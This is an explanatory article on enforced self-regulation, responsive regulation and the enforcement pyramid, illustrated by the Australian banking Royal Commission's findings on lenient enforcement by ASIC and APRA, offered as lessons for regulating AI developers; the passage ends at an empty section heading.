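# Lessons from failures of enforced self-regulation for overseeing AI developers

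## What is enforced self-regulation, and how is it meant to work?

Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, and a public regulator approves or checks them and punishes breaches. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in 1982 as a way to control corporate crime. It falls between direct regulation, in which the state writes detailed rules and inspects companies itself, and voluntary codes that no outsider enforces.

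*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) reviewed the artificial intelligence (AI) laws and proposals of the time and found that almost all of them required or encouraged firms to assess their own risks and plan how to manage them. The results of this approach in banking and other older industries are therefore evidence of how well it might work for overseeing AI developers.

### Why flexible oversight attracts lawmakers

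Firms know far more about their own operations than any visiting official. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) draws on interviews with over 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies, and its best examples come from the drug industry. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug firm, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Company inspectors could also set traps. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who measured a batch at 80 percent strength would assume the test was faulty and record 100, so he slipped weak samples into the line to see who noticed. Industry inspectors could also cover a larger share of firms. The National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45 percent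 of its members in 1968, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association in 1969.

Detailed rules also go out of date. Braithwaite argued that a regulation written in 1982 would tend to freeze methods of control at that year's state of the art. Executives at the drug companies with the best quality control complained that federal rules sometimes forced them to use second-best techniques. The problem is greater for AI. Hadfield and Clark point out that laboratories innovate faster than bureaucracies legislate, and that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable legal requirements.

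Detailed state rules can also encourage box-ticking, because a company can treat whatever they omit as somebody else's problem. One senior executive in Australia told Braithwaite that if the firm fudged a research result, finding out was the Health Department's job. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes the pattern that tends to follow, in which firms exploit loopholes, the state adds rules to close them, and inspectors concentrate on simple, visible violations and neglect deeper faults.

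Self-regulation appeals to governments partly because it moves much of the cost of inspection from the public budget to the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite call this a hidden tax, and they warn that a legislature short of cash may choose it even where public inspection would be cheaper. Risk-based regulation, which directs a regulator's effort to the firms and activities that pose the most danger, also appealed to regulators with limited resources. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policy makers wanted to lighten the load on industry and regulators often had too little time and money to watch everyone closely.

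### The 1982 proposal, step by step

Being better able to police itself does not make a company more willing to do so. Braithwaite called this the fundamental weakness of voluntary schemes. Firms will stop violations that cost them money and some that cost them nothing, but they will often ignore advice that would reduce their profits over the long term. His proposal still relies on the firm's knowledge, but tries to use outside pressure to make the firm act on it.

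Under enforced self-regulation, the legislature first sets minimum standards. For coal mining, it might require companies to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. Each company then drafts rules to suit its own operations. A regulator reads the draft, hears comments from citizens' groups and other interested parties, and either ratifies the rules or sends them back as too weak. Once the rules are ratified, the company does most of the policing. It must set up and pay for a compliance group that is independent of the managers it watches. Government inspectors mainly audit that group, checking its independence, its toughness and how many offenders the company has disciplined, but they also make spot checks of the plant. Firms too small to afford a compliance group remain under direct inspection.

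Breaking the ratified rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them. If managers refuse to fix a violation or discipline the people responsible, the compliance director must report the refusal to the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. Routine compliance reports stay confidential so that staff can write frankly, but only as long as the company follows their advice. Braithwaite expected much of the compliance to come from the duty to report. For most offences, giving way to the compliance director would be less damaging for managers than an investigation in which a prosecutor could put their own staff's warnings before a court.

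Parts of the scheme already existed. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration approved them. After a roof fall at the Vanhoose Coal Company killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for failing to comply with the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules. The carmaker Chrysler was penalized for departing from specifications in its own approved application, and a court upheld the penalties despite the company's argument that its vehicles still met federal emission limits. Drug-testing laboratories had to run internal quality units, but the Food and Drug Administration agreed not to ask for the units' reports of problems after companies objected that staff would write less candidly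 if officials would read them. No industry had both public punishment for breaking private rules and a compulsory internal unit to enforce them.

Braithwaite acknowledged that company lawyers would go over draft rules more closely than any government employee, and that some provisions would get past a regulator who had not grasped their effect. He conceded that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that firms also evade complicated public rules. Readers of early versions of his paper worried most about the compliance group, because managers who cannot dismiss its director can still cut its budget, refuse its travel or move it to worse offices. He replied that he had seen compliance groups in drug companies win internal disputes against executives who put profit ahead of safety. That is evidence, but it comes from an industry in which a defective batch brings lawsuits and angry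 customers, which gives the firm its own reasons to want a strict compliance group. Those reasons are weaker where customers cannot see the harm, or where people outside the firm bear it.

### Codes, principles and detailed rules

Braithwaite's main illustration, company accounts, helps to distinguish enforced self-regulation from similar approaches. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair". This is an example of principles-based regulation, in which the law states broad duties or outcomes and leaves firms to decide how to meet them. Prosecutors found the duty hard to use because a defendant could always produce an eminent accountant who considered its practice acceptable. Breaches of detailed rules would have been easier to prove, but no single set of rules could suit both a backyard business and a multinational bank, so legislatures generally preferred the vague standard.

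Under enforced self-regulation, each company would write specific accounting rules for its own circumstances, and the regulator would ratify them and make them available to investors. Breaking those rules would then be an offence, and experts would not need to argue over what is fair. A voluntary code could contain the same rules, but no public body could have rejected the draft or could punish the company for ignoring it. The text of a firm's rules is therefore little guide to which arrangement is in force, which depends on who can refuse the rules and who can penalise a breach. Similarly, a broad legal duty works like enforced self-regulation only if a regulator holds the firm to the particular means the firm has chosen to meet that duty.

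### Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

After ratifying a firm's rules, the regulator must still decide what to do when the firm breaks them. Ten years after the first article, Braithwaite and the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres addressed this question with responsive regulation, the theory that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate to harsher sanctions if a firm does not cooperate.

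Regulators are meant to start gently because people in business have mixed motives. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. When asked why, they said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Treating such people as cheats insults them and can destroy the goodwill that compliance depends on. Punishment also takes a lot of resources, and Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. But firms may exploit a regulator that relies on persuasion alone. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, whose experience with wartime price controls in the United States was that about 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75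 percent would probably comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

The enforcement pyramid turns this into a procedure. It arranges sanctions in order, with the width of each layer showing how often the regulator uses it. In the book's example, the base is persuasion, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the licence to operate and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a level if a firm resists, but is forgiving if the firm reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite cautioned that these particular sanctions might not suit banking, though they thought a pyramid would still work there. Australian financial regulation did adopt one, as the news site Crikey explained while a Royal Commission was examining why regulators so rarely escalated to tougher sanctions.

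The middle layers matter as much as the top. If a broadcasting regulator's only real power is to take a station off the air, it will be politically unable to use that power except for an extraordinary offence, and stations know it. A series of smaller sanctions always gives the regulator a plausible next move. A severe sanction at the top then makes the gentle ones at the bottom more persuasive. Ayres and Braithwaite called an agency a "benign big gun" when it can regulate gently because everyone knows what it could do. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, Braithwaite (2005) acknowledged that the severe sanction at the top is expensive and requires a capable state.

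A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and rises to enforced self-regulation, then to command regulation with discretionary punishment, and finally to command regulation with automatic punishment. Enforced self-regulation is a middle step, so a government can tighten regulation if an industry abuses it.

Severe sanctions will be rare if the pyramid works, because firms give way before the regulator reaches them, but they will also be rare if the regulator is timid. Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky surveyed ninety-six Australian regulators and found a cluster of agencies, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals any better than the others. A low count of prosecutions therefore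 can't show whether the pyramid works without evidence of how firms behaved.

### When compliance pays

A penalty will deter a firm that cares only about money if the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment exceeds the gain from the breach. In a case Braithwaite describes, Allied Chemical earned about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone, which it unlawfully discharged into the James River in Virginia. To deter a breach worth $600,000, the penalty must exceed $6 million if the company expects a one in ten chance of punishment, and $60 million if it expects a one in a hundred chance.

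Fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary clean-up efforts cost Allied almost $30 million. A firm that weighed that cost against one year's profit would have been deterred by any chance of punishment above one in fifty. Allied was not deterred, and its chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. The rule depends on someone with authority doing the calculation, which is one reason Braithwaite wanted compliance staff who could force bad news up to senior management. The chance of punishment also depends on both the chance that the regulator detects the breach and the chance that it then acts. If the chance that it acts is close to zero, even perfect detection and an enormous maximum fine achieve very little.

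Regulators and firms usually deal with each other repeatedly, which changes their incentives. Ayres and Braithwaite build on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side gains in the short run by exploiting the other's cooperation, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A firm cooperates by complying with the rules and defects by evading them, while a regulator cooperates by treating the firm flexibly and defects by enforcing the rules strictly.

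Some round numbers show how the game works. Let the firm receive 5 in a round when it cheats a cooperative regulator, 3 when both cooperate, and 1 when both defect. Let *w* be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one. It depends on the firm's patience and on how likely it is that there will be a next round, and it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the regulator answers any cheating with permanent strict enforcement. A firm that always complies receives 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A firm that cheats receives 5 once and 1 ever after, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Compliance is at least as good when

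*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The firm complies if it values the next round at least half as much as this one. Scholz's air pollution example gives the same threshold. In that example, the firm pays $1 million if it cheats a lenient regulator, $2 million if both cooperate and $3 million if both defect.

If the regulator never punishes, cheating brings 5 in every round and compliance brings 3, so the firm does better by cheating however much weight it gives the future. If each round of cheating instead has a chance *q* of triggering permanent enforcement, the weight required for compliance is 1/(1 + *q*). At *q* = 1 this is 0.5 again. At *q* = 0.1 it is about 0.91, so only a very patient firm will comply. Executives who expect to leave within a couple of years are unlikely to be that patient.

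Permanent punishment is harsher than anything responsive regulation recommends. Ayres and Braithwaite favour tit for tat, in which the regulator returns to cooperation as soon as the firm does. This forgiveness weakens deterrence. If the firm receives 0 for complying under strict enforcement, then cheating once and making amends brings it 5 and 0 over two rounds instead of 3 and 3, and the threshold rises from one-half to two-thirds. They think forgiveness is still worthwhile because real firms are not moved by money alone, and because a company that cannot regain the regulator's cooperation has no reason to reform.

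### Forbearance, capture and the third party

A regulator may leave a breach unpunished for different reasons. Forbearance is when it chooses not to use its powers against a breach it knows of or suspects. Regulatory capture is when its decisions come to favour the interests of the firms it oversees, because of money, careers, dependence on their information or a shared outlook. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat forbearance as proof of capture.

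A regulator can hold back from punishing firms without being captured by them. A broadcasting regulator may leave a modest offence unpunished because its only sanction, taking the station off the air, is too severe. An inspector may also give a willing firm a month to repair a fault, as responsive regulation advises. Less obviously, a captured regulator can still punish strictly. Under enforced self-regulation, an agency could approve weak rules to please a company and then punish every breach of them. An official of the British drug industry's association told Braithwaite that many government regulations were written in its offices, and enforcing such regulations strictly would not undo the industry's influence over their content. The survey of Australian agencies even suggested that corruption was more likely where close cooperation was combined with regular sanctions, although Ayres and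 Braithwaite call the data on this point "highly speculative".

They also argue that not all capture does harm. In their model, capture is the weight a regulator gives to the firm's interests alongside the public's. A little capture may stop the regulator from making more demands of a firm that already cooperates, which they call efficient capture. The harmful kinds are those in which the regulator keeps cooperating while the firm cheats.

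The conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also encourage capture. Trust develops when the same inspectors deal with the same few companies year after year, but so do friendships, favours and bribes. Agencies traditionally respond by rotating their staff and limiting their discretion, which protects against capture but also destroys the long relationships and flexibility that responsive regulation needs.

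Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is to add a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. A public-interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control, would receive all the information the regulator has, a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. Winning over several groups would take much more money and effort, all of which could be wasted if a single group resisted and went to court. Rival groups, or rivals within a group, could also displace leaders who had sold out to the company.

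Ayres and Braithwaite argue that public-interest groups chase symbolic victories mostly when they are shut out of real decisions, and that a group included in those decisions has more to gain from results. This is their answer to critics who might expect such groups to be zealots who wreck sensible compromises. The worry that groups will be too weak is harder to dismiss. A group without money, expertise or access to information cannot check anyone, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that tripartism will fail in those conditions unless the state pays for help. A published critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, contends that they underrate the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, so giving regulatory powers to public-interest groups is unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical and proposed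 to try it first where they thought it least likely to succeed, among nursing home residents.

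## What did Australia's banking Royal Commission find about the regulators?

Australia's financial regulators had graded powers much like those that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, from mild ones such as negotiated promises and small fixed penalties to severe ones such as court penalties and loss of licence. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, found that the regulators had rarely gone beyond the mild ones when dealing with the country's largest financial firms.

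The government set up the inquiry on 14 December 2017 with a budget of A$75 million, according to the Australian Treasury. Kenneth Hayne, a former judge of Australia's High Court, led it. He reported his findings in the Financial Services Royal Commission's *Interim Report* (2018) and *Final Report* (2019).

Australia divides financial regulation between two agencies, an arrangement known as "twin peaks" that goes back to a 1996–97 inquiry. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices the conduct of companies and financial firms. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds (called superannuation funds in Australia).

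Almost all of the conduct Hayne criticised went against existing norms, and the most serious of it broke existing laws. He did not trace the misconduct to gaps in the law, and found that "the law was too often not enforced at all, or not enforced effectively". *The problem with Australia's banks is one of too much law* (Monash Lens, 2018) similarly interpreted the interim report as showing too much law and too little enforcement.

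### Fees for no service

The best-documented example is the practice known as fees for no service, in which financial advice businesses charged customers for ongoing advice they never received. ANZ, one of the four major banks, acknowledged that more than 10,000 customers had paid between 2006 and 2013 for documented annual reviews that its planners never provided. National Australia Bank (NAB) acknowledged charging some customers who had no adviser for an adviser's services, in one case until January 2017. The other two major banks, Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) and Westpac, reported similar charges, as did the wealth manager AMP. *Hayne says banks have corporate watchdog in the bag* (West, 2018) reproduces these admissions in long extracts from the interim report, though its own commentary is fiercely critical of ASIC.

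ASIC announced in April 2015 that it was investigating the fees, and published a report in October 2016. In April 2018, a few days before the Commission first heard evidence about the fees, ASIC accepted enforceable undertakings from ANZ and two of CBA's advice businesses. An enforceable undertaking is a negotiated promise that a court can enforce and that the regulator accepts in place of other action. The Commission heard more evidence in August. In September, almost three and a half years after announcing its investigation, ASIC started its first civil penalty case over the fees, against two superannuation trustees, MLC Nominees and NULIS Nominees.

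According to the Financial Services Royal Commission's final report, some firms may have kept charging the fees until the Commission examined them in public. Hayne also described long negotiations between ASIC and the firms over how to repay customers, in which the firms were unwilling to accept that they had done wrong. He argued that a court ruling would have made this attitude much harder to maintain. Nobody can know whether an early court case would have stopped the fees, but a public investigation and a published report apparently did not stop all of them.

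ASIC also depended on firms to report their own breaches, which they were slow to do. ASIC (2018) reviewed how financial institutions reported significant breaches and found that the major banks took an average of 1,726 days, more than four and a half years, to identify one. They took another 150 days on average from starting an investigation to reporting the breach to ASIC. The breaches in the review cost customers about A$500 million.

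Braithwaite's 1982 scheme relied heavily on a duty to report, backed by criminal punishment. Australian law gave licensed financial firms ten days to report a significant breach, and ASIC believed that they often missed the deadline. But by April 2018 it had never taken a firm to court for this or asked the public prosecutor to do so, according to a passage of the interim report quoted in *ASIC concedes it doesn't know how to deter misconduct* (Hastie, 2018). The Australian duty therefore lacked the threat of punishment that Braithwaite's scheme relied on.

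### Ten years of action against the major banks

According to Hastie's account of the interim report, over about ten years ASIC brought 10 civil proceedings against the four major banks, issued them 45 infringement notices and accepted 13 enforceable undertakings. A firm that receives an infringement notice can close the matter without going to court by paying a fixed penalty for the alleged breach. The penalties in the notices to the major banks totalled less than A$1.3 million in the ten years to June 2018, an average of under A$29,000 each. ifa's *ASIC* (2018), an opinion piece in a trade publication for financial advisers, compared that total with CBA's profit for a single year, A$9.93 billion, which was about 7,000 times as much.

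ASIC objected to this reading of its record. It told the Commission that the figures left out much of its work and did not show it avoiding compulsory enforcement. It also said it had litigated twice as often as it had accepted undertakings, and the interim report's totals support this. Between January 2008 and May 2018, ASIC began 238 criminal and 277 civil proceedings against firms and individuals of every kind and accepted 194 undertakings. But Hayne's complaint concerned the largest firms, and against the major banks ASIC accepted more undertakings than it brought court cases, even before counting the 45 notices. According to the ifa piece, 70 percent of ASIC's enforcement outcomes came from a small-business team, which mainly prosecuted offences such as directors' failure to help liquidators.

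Evidence from the hearings showed that the four companies had been breaking the law for years, sometimes while ASIC was negotiating with them. Without that evidence, ten cases against them in ten years would not obviously be too few. A low count could have meant that gentle methods were working, as it could for the agencies in Braithwaite and Grabosky's survey.

*In defence of ASIC*, by Clinton Free, Dimity Kingsford Smith and Hannah Harris of the University of New South Wales, defends ASIC by comparing it with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which Hayne had praised. In 2016–17 the ACCC started 24 civil cases, accepted 14 undertakings and received payment for 11 infringement notices worth A$115,200. ASIC started 112 civil actions, accepted 16 undertakings and issued 74 notices worth A$4.3 million. By these figures ASIC went to court far more often, in absolute terms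 and relative to the undertakings it accepted. But the comparison has the same limitation as ASIC's own defence, because it does not separate large firms from small ones. The A$4.3 million in notices that ASIC issued to all recipients that year was more than three times what it had obtained from the major banks through infringement notices in ten years.

The Commission's interim report found that APRA "never went to court", as quoted in The Conversation's *Banking Royal Commission's damning report*. After that report came out, APRA sued people and companies associated with the wealth manager IOOF in December 2018, and Hayne wrote that it had seldom, if ever, brought such a case before. APRA's chair, Wayne Byres, told the Commission that if APRA were taking a lot of enforcement action, he would probably have to conclude that it was a poor supervisor, because ideally it should prevent problems.

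That is a reasonable view for an agency whose main job is to stop banks from failing, and which may worry that publicly denouncing a bank could unsettle its depositors. It fits less well with APRA's other duties, which included administering most of the law on how superannuation trustees must treat their members. ASIC's role there was limited mainly to disclosure. A trustee that harmed members without endangering its fund was therefore unlikely to face action from either agency. Hayne recommended that both agencies be able to enforce the trustees' duties to members.

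### Why notices and undertakings did not deter

Infringement notices were originally a way to punish minor offences without taking up a court's time. From 2004, Parliament extended ASIC's power to issue them to cover matters that call for judgement, such as whether a company has disclosed enough to investors, and later some consumer protection rules.

The Financial Services Royal Commission's final report uses the insurer AAI to illustrate the problem. ASIC issued AAI four notices alleging that it had made misleading statements about a policy, and AAI paid the total of A$43,200. Gary Dransfield, who gave evidence for the company, said it had never believed the advertising was misleading but had paid because it "felt that it was appropriate" to meet the regulator's requirements. He said the general view was that "we should pay the penalty [and] move on".

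AAI received A$426 million in premiums from the policies in the relevant year, so the penalty was

43,200 / 426,000,000 ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 percent.

An insurer pays out much of its premium income in claims, but suppose AAI kept only one cent of every premium dollar as profit, or A$4.26 million. If the disputed advertising accounted for just over 1 percent of that profit, it would have earned more than the notices cost. By the deterrence rule, the penalty would then have been too small to deter a firm that cared only about money, even one certain of receiving it.

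A firm that pays an infringement notice does not admit the breach, and the authorities can no longer bring a civil or criminal case over it. The regulator can report the notice as an enforcement action. Both sides therefore have reasons to prefer a notice to a court case. The Law Council of Australia called the use of notices for substantive breaches "lazy regulation" that gives the community no guidance about what conduct is unlawful. A government taskforce on ASIC's powers had rejected such criticisms in 2017 and recommended extending notices to more provisions. Hayne doubted that extending them had served the public well.

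Enforceable undertakings were meant for more serious matters. ASIC's published policy was to consider one only if it had begun an investigation and had reason to believe that a firm had broken the law, and only if an undertaking would achieve a more effective result than the alternatives. In practice, firms often acknowledged only that ASIC had reasonable "concerns" about their conduct, and the facts they agreed to were often not enough to establish a breach. Hayne pointed out that, without a court's decision, neither the firm nor ASIC nor the rest of the market could be sure that the conduct was wrongful. This also makes it harder to move up the enforcement pyramid, because a regulator that later wants to treat the firm as a repeat offender has no established first offence to cite.

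Some undertakings included a "community benefit payment", but the interim report found that these payments were far smaller than the penalties ASIC could properly have asked a court to impose. Undertakings did have some practical value, because they could bring an outside expert into a company, which a fine alone would not do. CBA's main advice business, for example, had to have the accounting firm Ernst & Young check whether it had repaid customers and improved its systems. Digital Finance Analytics' *ASIC concedes it doesn't know how to deter misconduct* reproduces ASIC's account of the results. Ernst & Young found that the company had tested too few customers' cases over about a year and that awareness of controls within the business was low.

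Undertakings also brought in more money when ASIC had already won in court. ASIC sued all four major banks over attempts to influence the bank bill swap rate, a benchmark used to price many financial products. In November 2017 a court found against ANZ and NAB and fined each A$10 million. Ten days later, ASIC accepted undertakings in which each bank agreed to pay A$20 million for the benefit of the community and another A$20 million towards ASIC's costs. The episode fits Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that gentler sanctions work best when firms have reason to fear severe ones.

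### Why did ASIC negotiate?

Hayne's main explanation was ASIC's enforcement culture. When ASIC learned of misconduct by a bank, it "almost always sought to negotiate what will be done in response", according to the interim report (quoted in Mortgage Business' *RC report slams ASIC response to misconduct*). Its first question seemed to be "How can this be resolved by agreement?" Hayne suspected that ASIC too often tried to accommodate the firm's wishes when it should have decided what it wanted and insisted on it. ASIC also appeared to give firms more time when they asked, without checking whether they needed it, and some programmes to repay customers took years to set up.

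The best evidence for this explanation is that ASIC's written policies already followed the enforcement pyramid and allowed much stronger action than ASIC took. Hayne therefore thought that rewriting the policies would achieve little unless staff also behaved differently. But "culture" is partly a name for the habit of negotiating, and does not explain how ASIC acquired that habit, though several other explanations might.

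One possible explanation is the breadth of ASIC's responsibilities. It administered eleven pieces of legislation, and the longest-standing complaint about them was their complexity. The Corporations Act had grown by 178 percent since 1981, and the Commission's staff needed 86 pages just to introduce the law on consumer credit. Hayne considered transferring some of ASIC's work to the ACCC but decided against it. He agreed with the Treasury that moving tasks between agencies does not reduce the amount of work, and that a regulator with strong leadership and enough resources can manage a broad remit. MinterEllison's *Additional powers (and funding) for ASIC rather than a narrower remit* (2018) reports that ASIC also opposed a split. Having too much to oversee could explain why a regulator misses breaches, but it is a weaker explanation for leniency towards breaches the regulator has already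 found.

A shortage of money could explain more of that leniency, because large banks are expensive to fight in court. ASIC told the Commission that bringing many more court cases would probably require a permanent increase in resources. Its chair, James Shipton, who had worked as a regulator in Hong Kong, said the financial regulators there were three times the size of Australia's after adjusting for the size of the financial sector. Free and colleagues noted that even after the government gave ASIC an extra A$70 million, its budget was tiny compared with the resources of the four major banks. They warned that more litigation could cause delays, reduce compensation for customers and leave less money for detecting misconduct.

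Hayne did not accept that a regulator with scarce resources should try to settle every breach by agreement. He argued that the expense of a court case is known when it ends, whereas avoiding one can lead to later misconduct that the case might have deterred. This is a good reason to spend limited funds on a few cases against large firms, which other firms are likely to notice. It does not show that ASIC could afford enough of these cases. ASIC also had an incentive to pursue small firms instead, because a regulator that judges itself by its number of enforcement outcomes can get more of them for the same money that way.

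Some of the available penalties were also too low to make litigation worthwhile. When Westpac lost its case over the benchmark rate, the court fined it A$3.3 million, the legal maximum. The judge said he would have imposed a penalty at least ten times larger if the law had allowed it. In other areas, ASIC could not seek any penalty. In a submission on insurance, ASIC (2018) asked for civil penalties against insurers that breach their duty of utmost good faith, and for powers over how insurers handle claims. Parliament was already considering a bill to raise penalties and add new ones when Hayne finished his work.

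However, low maximum penalties cannot explain why ASIC preferred tools that cost the banks even less. Westpac's single fine, which the judge thought inadequate, was more than twice the total value of all the infringement notices ASIC had issued to the major banks in ten years.

ASIC may also have feared losing. Civil penalty cases are harder to prove than ordinary civil claims, because courts will not rely on vague or indirect evidence when asked to punish someone, and individual defendants can refuse to incriminate themselves. But ASIC succeeded in at least 90 percent of the litigation it completed in each year from 2006–07 to 2012–13, according to figures from an Australian Senate inquiry. Over the same period, the number of cases it completed each year fell from 430 to 144. This success rate might reflect careful preparation, or a reluctance to bring any case that ASIC might lose. Hayne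 reminded ASIC that government rules allow an agency to bring an uncertain case if it has reasonable grounds, such as clarifying the law or addressing an industry-wide problem.

Settling also carried the risk that a court would reject the agreement. In late 2018 ASIC and Westpac agreed on a A$35 million penalty over allegations that the bank had not properly assessed whether borrowers could afford their loans. Justice Nye Perram refused to approve it because the proposed terms did not show that Westpac had broken the law. Free and colleagues feared that ASIC might now have to prove a breach for each loan, at enormous expense, and saw this as an argument for negotiated settlements. The refusal also supports Hayne's objection to undertakings, that a regulator should not settle a case without establishing what the firm did wrong.

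The remaining explanation is regulatory capture. SBS News' *Banking misconduct driven by 'greed,' royal commission report finds* reports that the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, accused ASIC and APRA of "working too closely" with the banks. Hayne, more cautiously, quoted the American scholar Malcolm Sparrow's warning that an agency with an unconditional preference for negotiation is "susceptible to capture". He also observed that staff who supervise a firm for years may give it too much credit for past good conduct, or explain away warning signs without realising it. This is the shared outlook described earlier, and it doesn't require bribes or promises of jobs. Free and colleagues replied that enforcement outside the courts "does not mean capture or weakness". Settlements alone do not prove capture, but ASIC's readiness to let banks influence the terms and timing of its response is more troubling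 than the number of settlements.

Banks and insurers also influenced the law. ASIC complained to the Commission that the industry had succeeded in "securing exceptions, carve outs or other qualifications" to earlier reforms, including exemptions for insurers from parts of consumer protection law. Firms can therefore weaken the rules an agency enforces even if the agency resists their pressure.

*Restoring Confidence in Consumer Financial Protection Regulation in Australia* (Schmulow, Fairweather and Tarrant, 2019) argues that the remedy for capture is a permanent board to oversee the regulators. A government inquiry proposed one in 2014, but the government rejected it because it thought existing forms of accountability, such as parliamentary hearings, could serve the same purpose. A later review of ASIC agreed that there was no need for "another regulator to regulate the regulators". Hayne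 disagreed and recommended a new authority to oversee both ASIC and APRA.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show exactly how much each contributed. ASIC had less reason to go to court because its funds were limited, penalties were low and it might lose. These constraints also weakened its position in negotiations, because a bank that does not expect to be sued has little reason to concede much. A habit of negotiating would have made this worse, since each settlement gave the banks more evidence that ASIC was unlikely to sue.

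### Was responsive regulation at fault?

ASIC defended the enforcement pyramid in its reply to the interim report, calling it a sound foundation for dealing with corporate misconduct, particularly by larger financial institutions. It quoted Braithwaite's view that applying the most severe punishment every time would be "unaffordable, unworkable and counterproductive", and told the Commission that there was a "dearth of knowledge and research" about what deters misconduct in finance. But it accepted that it should rely more on the courts and that its first question about misconduct should be "why not litigate?" While it reviewed its policies, the head of its enforcement committee would examine every decision to use a method other than litigation.

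Hayne did not reject the pyramid. He took it to reflect the practical facts that some breaches matter more than others and that regulators have limited time and money. But he thought that applying the highest level of response to serious breaches by large firms was entirely consistent with the model, and wrote that this "is what has been missing". On this view, ASIC had adopted responsive regulation without using the tougher responses in the upper half of the pyramid.

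The fees case supports Hayne's criticism. Firms spent years arguing over refunds and would not accept that they had done wrong. Even under responsive regulation, that resistance called for tougher action well before September 2018. Quoting Braithwaite on the folly of constant severe punishment did not answer Hayne's complaint that large firms were hardly ever punished severely.

Responsive regulation is open to some criticism because it leaves the decision to escalate to the regulator's judgement, and at each stage there is usually a plausible argument for giving the firm one more chance. An agency can therefore follow the model in its written policies while never using its upper levels of enforcement against a powerful firm. Hayne's response was that, instead of starting with persuasion, ASIC should have a court decide the consequences of any breach it could probably prove, unless it found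 a good reason to do something else.

### Recommendation 6.2

Hayne set out this approach in Recommendation 6.2 of the Financial Services Royal Commission's final report. He recommended that ASIC start by considering whether a court should determine the consequences of a breach. ASIC should use infringement notices mainly for administrative failings, such as filing a return late. It should rarely use them for matters of judgement, or against large corporations for anything other than purely administrative failings. Before accepting an undertaking, it should consider whether the result would deter the firm and others, and recognise the value of admissions. For breaches that carry a civil penalty, Hayne thought ASIC should generally refuse an undertaking unless the firm admitted breaking a specific provision. ASIC should also keep its enforcement staff as separate as possible from those who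 deal with firms day to day.

Hayne reasoned that a private plaintiff may drop a claim for any reason, but a regulator acts for the public and enforces consequences that Parliament has chosen. It therefore needs a reason based on the public interest not to seek them. Hayne accepted that such reasons exist, and he did not rule out negotiation before or during a case, but he wanted ASIC to decide first what outcome it was seeking.

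He also considered a more radical change, in which a separate agency would take over the decision to bring civil penalty cases, much as public prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges. ASIC would investigate and hand over the evidence once it reached a certain standard, and would keep its licensing powers and other tools. The new agency would build expertise in a specialised area of law. It would also have no continuing relationship with the banks, so capture at ASIC could not affect the decision to sue.

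Hayne rejected the idea for the time being. Removing such an important power from ASIC might have unforeseen effects on the rest of its work, particularly because Parliament had introduced civil penalties partly to give it the graded sanctions that the enforcement pyramid requires. More importantly, ASIC had admitted that its enforcement culture had to change. Hayne thought it should have time to show that it could make lasting changes, and that the government should reconsider if it still failed to enforce the law sufficiently over the coming years. ASIC (2026) has since reported a record A$830 million in court-imposed civil penalties for the year to June 2026.

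A separate agency would also have left ASIC to decide what to investigate and how thoroughly, so a timid ASIC could still have sent the new agency too few cases.

### Industry codes

Australian banks and insurers also promised to follow codes of practice that their own industry associations had written. In the interim report, Hayne asked whether such self-regulation could identify misconduct and compensate its victims. In the final report, he recommended that industry codes contain "enforceable code provisions", and that a breach of one of these provisions be a breach of the law. He also recommended applying this to the banking and insurance codes specifically, and extending the power to impose sanctions under the insurance codes.

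This would move the codes from voluntary self-regulation towards the scheme that Braithwaite proposed in 1982, except that each industry, rather than each firm, would write the rules. The industry could still draft rules that suit its business, and customers would no longer depend on an industry body to act when a bank broke its promise. But Hayne also criticised ASIC for not enforcing the laws it already had. Giving the codes legal force would deter banks and insurers only if ASIC or customers were prepared to take them to court.

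## What happened when the regulator began to ask "Why not litigate?"

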